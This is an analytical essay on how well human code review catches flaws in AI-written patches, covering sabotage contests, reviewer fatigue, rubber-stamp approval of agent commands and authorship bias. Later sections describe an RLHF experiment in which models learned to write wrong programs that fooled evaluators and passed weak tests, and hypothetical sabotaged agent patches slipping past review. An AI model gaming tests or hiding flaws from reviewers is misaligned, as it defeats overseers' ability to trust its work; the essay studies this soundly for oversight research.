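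The judges wanted source code that would pass a rigorous inspection. If someone found the flaw, it also had to look like an honest mistake. This rule excluded programs that were merely impossible to read, which a sensible reviewer would reject. The judges could also consider how well an entry achieved its harmful goal. In 2008, for instance, they considered how closely the recovered image matched the original.

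Programmers have since held similar contests for other languages, including Rust and Solidity, which people use to write programs for the Ethereum blockchain.

The winning entries show that harmful code can look innocent even to experienced programmers who know the language. The prize was only a gift certificate for $100 or $200, so a government or a criminal group could presumably put in much more effort than the contestants did.

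But we can't work out from the contests how often reviewers would miss such code. Suppose a contest gets 50 entries and an ordinary reviewer would catch 49 of them. The organisers publish the one that works, and it looks as impressive as it would if the reviewer had missed all 50. To calculate a miss rate, we would also need to know how reviewers did on the losing entries, which the contests did not record.

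Unlike a maintainer, the judges knew that every program was malicious and what harm it was supposed to do, so they had to imagine how the code would look to someone who suspected nothing. They might underestimate an entry because its flaw seems obvious once you know about it, or overestimate one because they admire its cleverness. About a third of the entries in 2015 also used the same basic technique, which must have become easy for the judges to recognise by the end, whereas a maintainer might meet it once in a career.

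### Are deliberate flaws harder to find than accidents?

None of this evidence gives a fair comparison between deliberate flaws and accidental ones, because the conditions differed too much.

| Test | Did reviewers expect a flaw? | What they reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQL injection (Braz and colleagues, first review) | No | One change, 80 reviewers | 65% found it |
| Hack-a-Vote | Yes | One class's hacks, two pairs per system | A pair found roughly 80% |
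| Minnesota's patches | No | Three flawed patches | Maintainers accepted none, sometimes for unrelated reasons |
| Underhanded C Contest | Yes | All the entries | No count of what reviewers would miss |

In a comment on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), the kernel maintainer Al Viro doubted that a patch would have recognisable features just because its author meant harm. He thought it would be much more valuable to study which features of a patch go with looser review, but said this would take a properly designed experiment with valid statistics.

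Viro is right about any single patch. If two people submit the same flawed code, one by accident and the other on purpose, a reviewer who reads only the code is equally likely to find the flaw in either case. Intent matters because it affects which flaws people submit. Suppose there are five kinds of flaw, and reviewers miss 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of them. If accidental flaws are spread evenly among the five kinds, reviewers will miss half of them. A saboteur who knows these rates will always choose the last kind, which reviewers miss 90% of the time. The average miss rate for accidental flaws can therefore be far below the rate for sabotage, even if it was measured in an excellent experiment.

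In practice the advantage is smaller, because a saboteur has to guess what reviewers will overlook, and the flaw has to serve the saboteur's purpose. Planting a flaw also takes skill. One of the Minnesota researchers' four attempts failed because the code that was meant to be flawed was correct.

However, a saboteur may be able to try more than once. If reviewers miss only 10% of deliberate flaws, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A project can prevent this by banning the author after the first attempt, but only if somebody recognises it as an attack. The contest's honest-mistake rule is important because a reviewer who finds the flaw and takes it for carelessness will correct it, and may go on trusting the person who sent it.

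The kernel's developers misjudged intent in both directions. One reviewer spent time trying to mentor the sender of a deliberately flawed patch, according to a comment on the Board's report. Eight months later, Kroah-Hartman mistook Pakki's honest but poor work for an attack. Reading a patch may be enough to find a flaw, but not to work out why it is there.

Most flaws in AI-written patches are presumably accidental, so the miss rates for ordinary flaws are the better starting point. Those rates would be too low if an agent's operator, or someone who had tampered with the agent, wanted a flaw to get through. Acceptance might then provide no reassurance. Suppose one patch in 10,000 is sabotaged, and reviewers accept 80% of sound patches, as in the original example, and 90% of sabotaged ones, because their authors took great care over them. The chance that an accepted patch is sabotaged is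 then about 1.1 in 10,000, slightly higher than before review.

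## Do workload and fatigue turn review into rubber-stamping?

Most people in the detection experiments reviewed only one change. A maintainer of a busy project may review several patches a day for years, and most of them may be fine. If that routine makes the maintainer less likely to notice a flaw, the miss rates from the experiments underestimate how often maintainers miss flaws. At worst, the maintainer starts rubber-stamping, or approving changes without examining them closely enough to find flaws.

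Reviewers may lose attention during a long session, search less thoroughly when flaws are rare, or have less time for each patch because there are more of them. The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A break might restore attention, but it won't give more time to a reviewer who has twice as many patches to read as last year.

### Attention during a long session

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people keeping watch began to miss signals. In experiments published in 1948, he had people look for occasional signals on a simulated radar display for up to two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

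Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two main explanations. Observers may become less sensitive, or worse at telling a signal from everything else, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In code review, either change would cause a reviewer to miss more flaws, but a reviewer who demands stronger evidence would also reject fewer sound patches. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who argue that much of the decline comes from people raising their standard of evidence because of motivation and effort. If that is right, better incentives might reverse some of it.

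We can't infer from these radar studies how long a code reviewer can work before missing more flaws. A radar observer who looks away can miss a signal for good, but a code reviewer can pause, reread a function or run the program. Reading code may also be tiring in ways these studies didn't measure.

### When flaws are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target and to stop searching sooner, as Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced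 concept change*. Some misses may be hasty answers, since participants in a later experiment caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response.

Professionals also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

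These are all visual searches, and researchers don't seem to have tested the effect in code review. Working out what code does is quite different from spotting a knife in an X-ray image, but the tendency to stop looking early could plausibly carry over. The experiments by Braz and colleagues would not have revealed it, because every code change in them was flawed.

If the effect did carry over unchanged, better code would make review less informative. Suppose reviewers never reject a sound patch, but miss 7% of flawed patches when half of all patches are flawed and 30% when only 1% are. In the first case, review reduces the chance of a flaw from 50% to 6.5%, almost eightfold. In the second, it reduces the chance from 1% to 0.3%, a little over threefold. The accepted code is much safer in the second case, but mostly because the patches were better before review. If reviewers had still missed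 only 7% of flawed patches, the chance of a flaw would have fallen to 0.07%.

Some kinds of flaws may also be rare even if flaws in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees missing tests and clumsy names may keep finding those while overlooking a type of vulnerability that turns up once a year.

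### More patches in the same working day

AI agents can produce code faster than people can read it, which is the simplest reason to expect worse review. A reviewer with two hours a day can spend 24 minutes on each of five patches, but only six minutes on each of 20. The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over "AI slop"* summarises a study of 1,154 developer posts, including one in which a developer complained that their team had 30 pull requests a day and six reviewers. The researchers searched for discussions of "AI slop", so the posts show what overload can look like but not how common it is.

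The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and would benefit if people thought human reviewers couldn't cope.

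Other answers suggest that manual review does not always mean full understanding. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Respondents were giving opinions about their own and their colleagues' work, and the survey did not test whether those who understood less missed more flaws.

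Patches are also getting larger. In the same survey, 67% of respondents said that pull requests had grown. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume at the software company Salesforce rose by about 30%, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines.

People seem likely to miss more in larger changes, and Paul and colleagues found that Chromium OS reviewers missed more vulnerabilities in changes that touched more directories. But the number of problems reviewers report doesn't show how many they missed. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which advertises an AI reviewer, Anthropic reports that the reviewer finds an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large ones and more than 10 in the small ones. The AI may be overlooking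 more in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code with little wrong in it. We can't tell which without knowing how many flaws the code contained. Counts of what human reviewers find in long and short sessions have the same problem.

Reviewers also spend time on patches that are never merged. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) looked at 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Projects had rejected 1,497 of them (46%). In a sample of 306 rejected fixes, the median size for each rejection reason ranged from 81 to 293 changed lines, excluding cases where the agent itself had failed. Rejected fixes received about as many comments as merged ones, which had a median of two.

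Abujadallah and colleagues conclude that almost half of the review comments are wasted. That is too harsh for comments on fixes that reviewers rejected as wrong, since finding such fixes is the purpose of review. It is fairer for comments on fixes that projects closed because another pull request had replaced them or because they had been inactive for a while. Line and comment counts don't measure working hours, so the study can't show how much time reviewing these fixes took away from other patches.

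A heavier workload doesn't always lead to more incidents per change. At Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most new code. Engineers also stopped supervising every step of the agents' work. Incidents increased roughly in line with the number of changes, so the average change was apparently about as likely to cause one as before. Better agents may have made up for weaker review, or the review that engineers dropped may have caught few problems.

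### Approving an agent's commands

The clearest evidence on approval fatigue concerns commands rather than patches. A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex. The 97% approval rate alone is poor evidence of this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of them.

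In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests.

All three causes could have contributed to this decline. Testers who had seen 50 requests had been working for longer, had seen only safe commands, and may have wanted to get on with the task. Anthropic also does not say that it randomized when the dangerous request appeared, so people who reached their 50th request may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own computer, since the test environment contained none of their own code.

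Anthropic published the results to promote an automated check that replaces most permission requests. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%. Anthropic does not report how often the check or the testers blocked safe commands in this test.

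Smaller studies also suggest that people often approve requests just to get rid of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn tool developers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired.

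Careful reading doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, the permission request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

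*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the same study. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions don't show how many problems users missed, and an agent that works without asking also gives its user more to interrupt.

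Reviewing a patch is less urgent than approving a command, because a reviewer can usually put a pull request aside, while an unanswered permission request stops the agent's work. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people pay attention to some of what agents send them, so the miss rate for patches is probably much lower than the 86% for dangerous commands.

### Do reviewers become easier to please?

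The most direct evidence for patches comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people over about seven months. Each had reviewed AI-written pull requests at least ten times, for a total of 11,429 reviews. On GitHub, a reviewer can approve, request changes or just comment, so one pull request may receive several reviews before anyone approves it.

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
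|---|---|---|
| Approvals (first and second half) | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Requests for changes (first and second half) | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review (first and last tenth) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review (first and second half) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to approving AI code and inspected it less. They note that the typical size of the pull requests barely changed. They also found that approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

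However, the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but keep inspecting as thoroughly, whereas comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because if the code has fewer problems, a thorough reviewer will approve it more often and find less to comment on.

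The order of reviews may also explain some of the change, because people usually comment on a pull request first and approve it last. The median reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, so the first tenth of their reviews is the first one or two, often the opening comments on a first pull request. The last tenth is likely to include a final approval. This could exaggerate the 14.5-percentage-point rise in approvals from the first tenth to the last, although it should matter less for the comparison between halves.

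Other data don't suggest that people approve AI code without scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds might mean greater care, or the AI code might have needed more correction.

People who reviewed a lot of AI code came to approve it more often. It is still unknown whether they also missed more flaws.

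### Telling a rubber stamp from a quick review

Researchers usually have to infer how carefully someone reviewed a patch from the traces the review left on GitHub, and each trace that suggests carelessness also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it looks suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval within minutes | There was too little time to read the patch | The patch is small, or the reviewer had already discussed or read it |
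| No comments | The reviewer may not have looked | The reviewer found nothing wrong, or gave feedback in person |
| No edits before the merge | Nobody asked for improvements | The patch was good when it arrived |
| Corrections soon after the merge | The reviewer missed something | The team had planned to improve the code in a second step |
| A long run of approvals | The reviewer is approving from habit | The author keeps sending good patches |

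A slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* quotes vendor figures showing that the median review time rose by 441.5%, while the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Reviewers may be reading more slowly, but it is more likely that patches are waiting longer in a queue. Osmani cautions that the companies behind such figures sell products in this market.

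*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows that even people inside a team can learn little from these signs. Manji leads the engineers at Bashi AI, a financial software startup that requires someone other than the author to approve each change. In two weeks of October 2026, all 263 merges to the main version of the code, excluding automatic updates, met that rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which.

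The startup's history also includes many approvals that were quick for a good reason. Its settings cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards. This happened 106 times over about three weeks, and in 29 of those cases the change only brought the patch up to date with the rest of the project. One of the two engineers who review code there said that re-approving an unchanged patch took "close to zero effort". A researcher who measured only the second approval would probably mistake it for a rubber stamp.

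Long comments can make a review look more careful than it was. One engineer approved eight of an agent's pull requests within ten minutes and wrote a review of 459 to 870 characters for each. According to one of the engineers, AI agents draft such reviews and a person checks their findings before posting. The engineer who approved the eight pull requests may have done real checking, but the length of the comments isn't evidence of it.

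Short comments are difficult to classify too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counted remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") together with substantive feedback because the two overlapped too much to separate. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, about 26% of people's comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. In the same comparison, 29% of the AI-written pull requests and 35% of the human-written ones had no recorded review, so missing reviews are not unique to AI code.

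Even after a careful review, a flaw that the reviewer found can get through. One of Manji's engineers approved two AI-built pull requests on condition that someone fixed a figure that would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, and both were merged without the fix.

Asking reviewers what they did can be more informative than counting their comments. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something beyond the changed lines, such as real data or extreme values. One engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer, even though the project's automated checks had passed. However, this evidence comes from only two people, and Manji is their manager.

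### When skimming makes sense

Reading every line with equal care may not be the best use of a reviewer's time. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends having AI check every pull request while people focus on whether the change does what they intended and whether its risks are acceptable. Anthropic sells such reviews, but the case for selective attention doesn't depend on using them.

An example with invented numbers shows when skimming helps. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 40 patches. Ten are risky, and 30% of those are flawed, compared with 2% of the other 30. The reviewer misses 90% of flawed patches when spending five minutes on each, 60% with 15 minutes and 20% with 45 minutes. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on every patch would miss about 2.2 of the 3.6 flawed patches expected. One who spends 45 minutes on each risky patch and skims the others for five minutes each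 would miss about 1.1.

| How the reviewer spends ten hours | Flawed patches accepted, on average |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes on every patch | 2.2 |
| 45 minutes on each risky patch, 5 on the rest | 1.1 |
| 45 minutes on ten patches chosen at random, 5 on the rest | 2.6 |

Skimming most of the patches halves the number of flaws that get through, but only because the reviewer knows where the risk is. Without that knowledge, it would be better to give every patch the same attention. Even with it, approval of a skimmed patch is almost no evidence that the patch is sound, because it lowers the chance of a flaw only from 2% to 1.8%. Someone who later sees the 40 approvals will not know which patches the reviewer examined carefully.

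Selective reviewers should be able to say beforehand which changes deserve more time, and their choices should not depend on how many patches are waiting. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules and database structure should go to an engineer responsible for that area. Selective reviewers should also slow down when they find something unexpected in a patch they had planned to skim. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do this, as 86% approved the dangerous command even though it was plainly visible.

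A team can also check whether the patches it skims are safe. Gill said most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes go out without human review, but the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, others check their work until their record improves. Few teams seem able to do the same. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look, and only 22% said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users.

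## Do authorship labels, polish or training for approval change the verdict?

Reviewers usually know whose name is on a patch, and often whether an AI wrote it. METR hid the authorship of its patches in case this knowledge swayed the maintainers. Other researchers have tested for this effect by showing people the same code under different labels.

### The same code under different names

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed computer science students 60 real pull requests. Before each one, the students saw a picture of a man, a woman or a computer as its supposed author, although people had written all the code. The researchers split the students into two groups and showed each group a different supposed author for the same pull request. The students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each change, which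 averaged fewer than three lines.

The students accepted 78.0% of the patches with the machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are biased against machines, but most of the difference arises because the students accepted more patches with a woman's picture. With roughly 570 judgments per label, the gap of 1.7 percentage points between the machine label and the man's picture could easily be chance. The students showed a clearer prejudice in their opinions, describing the machine's patches as worse 23 times and as better only eight times.

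The students reviewed the code in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes, but these measurements provide little evidence about AI authorship. The researchers used the scans to distinguish male from female reviewers with about 69% accuracy. They found no detectable difference between the author labels in broad measures of eye movement.

A label may still affect where people look. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, had ten students review six patches to a charting program, each credited to either a human developer or an automatic repair tool. Acceptance did not differ detectably, but the students looked more at the code when they thought a person had written the patch, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had. Paying more attention to the tests could be risky when a patch passes them but has an error they don't cover.

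More recent experiments with professionals have had mixed results. Acar, Gai and colleagues found in *Research* (2025) that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code when they believed the engineer had used AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), summarising that work in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, add that the penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

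Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 98% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. Random labels described the author as very junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the results rule out a competence penalty as large as the earlier one. But some reviewers may have overlooked the label, since it was only part of a short message accompanying the code.

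Engineers did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior colleague's work. Some AI agents open pull requests under their operator's account, so a respected engineer's name might make an agent's code look safer than it is. But reviewers left about as many comments under either seniority label, so the label may have influenced their opinions of the code more than how closely they checked it.

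Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues report ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs participants found under each label. Some participants left no comments on the faulty code, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

Reviewers seem to spend more time on code that they believe an AI wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60% for one 25-line passage. The jumps between the points where their eyes rested were no shorter, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness. This measure is narrow, since someone who reads a passage twice may notice more the second time. The researchers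 also planted faults in the code but did not check who found them.

In interviews, 12 of the 32 reviewers said they had judged the labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI tended to look for untidy code, while those who distrusted it looked for errors in logic. The same label could therefore make one reviewer more likely to catch a logical error and another less likely.

Of these studies, only the one by Bertram and colleagues reports whether the label affected how accurately people judged the patches. They found no difference, though one would have been hard to detect with only ten students. A label that only made reviewers stricter about all patches would barely change the value of acceptance as evidence. If it lowered the acceptance of both flawed and sound patches in the original example by four percentage points, the flawed share of accepted patches would fall only from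 6.5% to 6.3%.

### Disclosing AI use to real projects

For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, Sabău (2026) submitted 90 pull requests to 45 open-source projects. GitHub Copilot wrote the code, and Sabău checked it before submission. The pull requests addressed small tasks that projects set aside for newcomers.

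Thirty of the projects had no visible configuration for AI agents. Sabău disclosed the use of AI to half of these projects. Maintainers merged 18 of the 30 pull requests with a disclosure and 17 of the 30 without one. Sabău concludes that disclosure made no meaningful difference to acceptance among repositories of the same type.

The numbers are too small to support that firmly. They are compatible with anything from a penalty of about 22 percentage points to an advantage of about 28. The disclosed and undisclosed patches also went to different projects, some of which may have accepted patches more readily.

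The reasons for rejection suggest that disclosure mattered to some maintainers. Maintainers explicitly rejected six of the disclosed pull requests, four of them for reasons related to AI. Two violated policies against mainly AI-generated contributions, one lacked evidence of testing, and one was passed over for a rival patch because the maintainer did not want fully AI-generated code. Maintainers also explicitly rejected six of the undisclosed pull requests, including two under an AI policy that did not exist when Sabău submitted them. They rejected another two because the contributor had answered a maintainer's design questions only with more code.

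Once maintainers engaged with a patch, though, well over half of the points they raised in both groups concerned the quality or correctness of the code.

The other 15 projects had set up tools for AI agents, and Sabău always disclosed AI use to them. They merged only 10 of 30 pull requests. Of the 20 they didn't merge, 16 went 30 days without any activity, so neglect explains most of the low rate. A team that uses agents itself may not particularly want to review a stranger's AI-written patch.

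Surveys may exaggerate how much authorship affects real decisions. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers who were less willing to accept a cleanup written by AI than one written by a human far outnumbered those who were more willing. But the survey asked each person to compare human and AI patches directly, which made authorship hard to ignore. The researchers warn against attributing the differences to authorship alone.

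### Polish, descriptions and passing tests

Many programmers think AI code gets through review because it looks good. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* quotes one who wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another who complained of senior engineers approving tidy code with subtle bugs. The researchers drew on blog posts and online discussions, some of which may be marketing or written by AI. They offer the idea as a hypothesis to test and do not claim to have measured the effect.

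Polish could plausibly change the verdict, given what reviewers say they look at. The students in the experiment by Huang and colleagues most often mentioned the quality of the comments, whether the description matched the code, how readable the code was and what it did. A patch can have good comments, a matching description and readable code and still be wrong.

Tidy code might also help people find bugs, because it leaves them more attention for the logic. In *Prioritizing Tasks in Code Repair*, Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues paid programmers to repair a faulty image-processing program. They told some to concentrate on one aspect, such as its readability or how well it ran. Those programmers improved that aspect more but neglected others. A reviewer busy with clumsy names and missing comments could similarly overlook a serious error. The evidence is thin, since the analysis covers only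 45 people in four groups, after the researchers excluded another 61 who made no changes or submitted someone else's work.

Confident writing can also help a wrong answer win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed AI responses that were assertive or long. Those findings may not apply to patch descriptions, which reviewers can compare with the code. *Merged, Not Measured* found that performance fixes whose text included a measurement were no more likely to be merged than those without one, so maintainers do not seem easily impressed by supporting evidence, good or bad.

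Passing tests are evidence that a patch works, but they can also discourage people from looking further. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some defects in an agent's code passed the automated checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 of these defects when the checks had failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. They apparently trusted the agent more after it had done well.

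These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. A better measurement would include a group doing the same work without an agent, to show how many of the defects people would have missed anyway.

Merging an agent's patch without human review can be an extreme case of the same bias, but it seems to have become less common. In the projects examined for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of merged AI-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can hold, because a project can review more of its AI patches while checking each of them less carefully.

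### An experiment in training for approval

Labels and polish affect how people judge an existing patch, while training affects which patches an AI writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The model learns to do correct work if people can reliably recognise it, but otherwise it may learn to do work that only looks correct.

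Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two small language models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each answer. The researchers trained it once with a reward based on people's judgments of such arguments and once with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot responses. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer.

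The other model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this stand-in because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Results from the two tests matched human verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched each other. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own examples.

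| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training made people approve more of the models' work but hardly made the work more correct. The miss rate, shown in the last column, rose by between 18 and 24 percentage points. After training, the evaluators approved more than half of the wrong answers to the questions, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. These questions may have been unusually hard, since the researchers calculated the miss rate only from those that the model got wrong both before and after training.

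The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and wrote slightly more tests for them, so fatigue or laziness doesn't explain the result for the programs. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student tried, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

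The misleading programs were harder to read, not more polished in the usual sense, because they had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied more on simple tests, and the model had learned to write programs that passed those. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

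Methods for catching deliberate sabotage may not catch this kind of error. Earlier researchers detected flawed programs almost perfectly by analysing the internal activity of a model trained to write them on cue. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model, it did little better than guessing.

The models in this experiment were far weaker than today's agents, and the evaluators were not maintainers reviewing familiar code. The programming result also comes from only ten people, although nine of them made more errors after the training. The experiment shows that training can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in current agents.

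### Why the miss rate can rise as code improves

Training on approval can raise the miss rate even if the model learns no new ways to fool reviewers. Suppose that 50% of its patches are sound, 40% have a flaw that reviewers usually notice, and 10% have a flaw that they usually miss. Reviewers accept every sound patch, 10% of those with a visible flaw and 90% of those with a hidden one. The developer then trains the model to produce the three kinds of patch in the proportions found among the accepted patches, and later repeats the process.

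| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound patches | 50% | 79% | 85% |
| Patches with a visible flaw | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Patches with a hidden flaw | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Miss rate | 26% | 65% | 86% |
| Flawed share of accepted patches | 21% | 15% | 13% |

Training for approval improves the code and makes accepted patches safer. But almost all the remaining flaws are hidden, so the reviewers' approval becomes much weaker evidence. Review reduces the share of flawed patches from 50% to 21% before training, but only from 15% to 13% after two rounds of it. Someone who still assumed that reviewers miss 26% of flawed patches would think that about 4% of the accepted patches were flawed, when the true figure is 13%.

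For the same reason, miss rates measured on human-written code may not apply to AI code. Programmers also learn from reviewers and may stop making the mistakes that reviewers catch. But a developer can train a model on far more judgments than one programmer receives, and can select directly for approval. If that training removes mainly the flaws that people notice, reviewers will miss the remaining flaws at higher rates than Braz and colleagues measured.

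Real training could turn out better or worse than the example. A model that gets better at programming in general may also make fewer hidden errors. But it may learn ways of getting approval that were rare in its earlier work, as the trained model in the programming experiment seems to have done. The result also depends on who judges the code, since a flaw that a hired evaluator misses in ten minutes may be obvious to a maintainer who has worked on the same files for years.

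### When tests supply the reward

Developers of coding models also use verifiable rewards, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, they can run the model's program against a set of tests and reward the model only if the program passes. This penalises any flaw the tests detect, even one that every human reviewer would have missed.

Wen and colleagues have some evidence that this helps. In an additional experiment, they rewarded the programming model only when its program passed every available test, an average of 34 per problem. Its programs became more correct, and the evaluators' miss rate rose much less than under the weaker reward. The evaluators also became better at knowing when to be confident.

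But the weaker reward also consisted of tests. The programming experiment was meant to imitate human approval, but the model learned to satisfy two simple ones. A verifiable reward is therefore only as good as what it verifies. If we replaced the reviewers in the worked example with a set of tests, training would favour whatever flaws those tests miss.

This may have happened with at least one model. In METR's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers found more functional errors in its passing patches. That pattern could have other causes, and METR did not examine how the models were trained.

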